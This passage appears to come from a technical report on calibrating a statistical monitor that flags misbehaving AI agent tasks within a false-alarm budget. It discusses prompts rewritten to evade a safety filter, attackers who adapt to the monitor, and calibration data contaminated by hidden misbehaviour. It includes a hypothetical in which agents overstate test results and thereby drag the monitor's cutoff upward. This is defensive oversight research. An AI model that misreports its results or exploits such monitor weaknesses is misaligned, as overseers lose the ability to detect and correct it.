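The method was tested on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade a safety filter. A small text classifier sorted the prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on the ordinary prompts to 59.1% on the rewritten ones. The method returns a set of possible classes, and these sets still included the right class at least as often as the theory guarantees, although the method used only about 5% of the labels. The sets were only somewhat larger than those from adaptive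 conformal inference, which used every label.

The theoretical guarantee is too loose for the company's false-alarm limit. With a year of traffic and 32 possible thresholds, it would allow a shortfall of about 1.4 percentage points, 14 times the whole limit. The method would also need about 300 labels a day, while the company's reviewers can complete 120 audits. The guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses all the inputs in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the monitor's responses.

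Skalse and colleagues give probes on hidden states as an example of a possible use for their method, but they didn't test one. None of these papers tests an online update on the scores of an activation detector, so there is little basis for predicting how well such an update would work at a 0.1% limit.

### Misbehaviour hidden in the calibration data

A rolling window of live traffic contains whatever misbehaviour occurred in it. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show how this affects false alarms. If the calibration set contains $n_0$ normal tasks and $n_1$ misbehaving ones, then

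$$\Pr(p \le \alpha \mid \text{normal}) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F_1)$$

where $F_1$ is the expected share of the hidden misbehaviour that scores at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the company calibrates on 100,000 tasks with a false-positive limit of 0.1%, which puts 100 tasks above the cutoff. If ten tasks involve misbehaviour and eight of those score above the cutoff, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.092%, which hardly matters. If 100 involve misbehaviour and 80 score above it, the rate falls to about 0.02%. The company then gets only 20 false flags a day and misses cases it could have reviewed.

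The opposite error is tiny. If all 100 misbehaving tasks scored below the cutoff, the bound on the false-positive rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.1001%. Hidden misbehaviour in the calibration set is therefore a much greater risk to detection than to the review budget.

Bashari and colleagues tested three responses on six sets of images, using a detector that reads the internal features of an image-recognition network. They compared leaving the calibration set alone, removing the highest scores unread, and checking the 50 highest scores and removing only the confirmed outliers. With a 1% limit:

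| Outliers in calibration set | False-positive rate, left alone | False-positive rate, highest scores removed unread | False-positive rate, 50 highest checked | Relative gain in detection from checking 50 | Relative gain from perfect cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% | 96% |

Removing high-scoring images without checking them broke the limit every time because some of them were normal, even though the number removed matched the true number of outliers. Checking 50 images at random and calibrating on the normal ones detected no outliers, because 50 examples are too few to set a 1% cutoff.

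Their proof that checking the highest scores is approximately safe requires checking at most $\alpha(n+1)$ of them, which is 100 for the company. Reviewers will already have read most of those 100 tasks because they were flagged, so cleaning the calibration set takes little extra work.

The experiments used the true labels, but reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers recognised only half of the 80 high-scoring cases, the false-positive rate would be about 0.06%.

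Misbehaviour that reviewers don't recognise at all is worse. Suppose a model update gives agents a habit of overstating test results in one task in 1,000. The detector gives these tasks high scores, but reviewers pass them as normal. At first the number of flags roughly doubles. As the tasks enter the rolling window, their high scores push the cutoff up until the count returns to 100 a day. The monitor appears to be working normally again, but its cutoff is now set as if the habit were normal traffic, so it catches less of other misbehaviour. The team should therefore test each new cutoff on its staged cases of misbehaviour before it goes live, and hold it back if it catches fewer than the old one.
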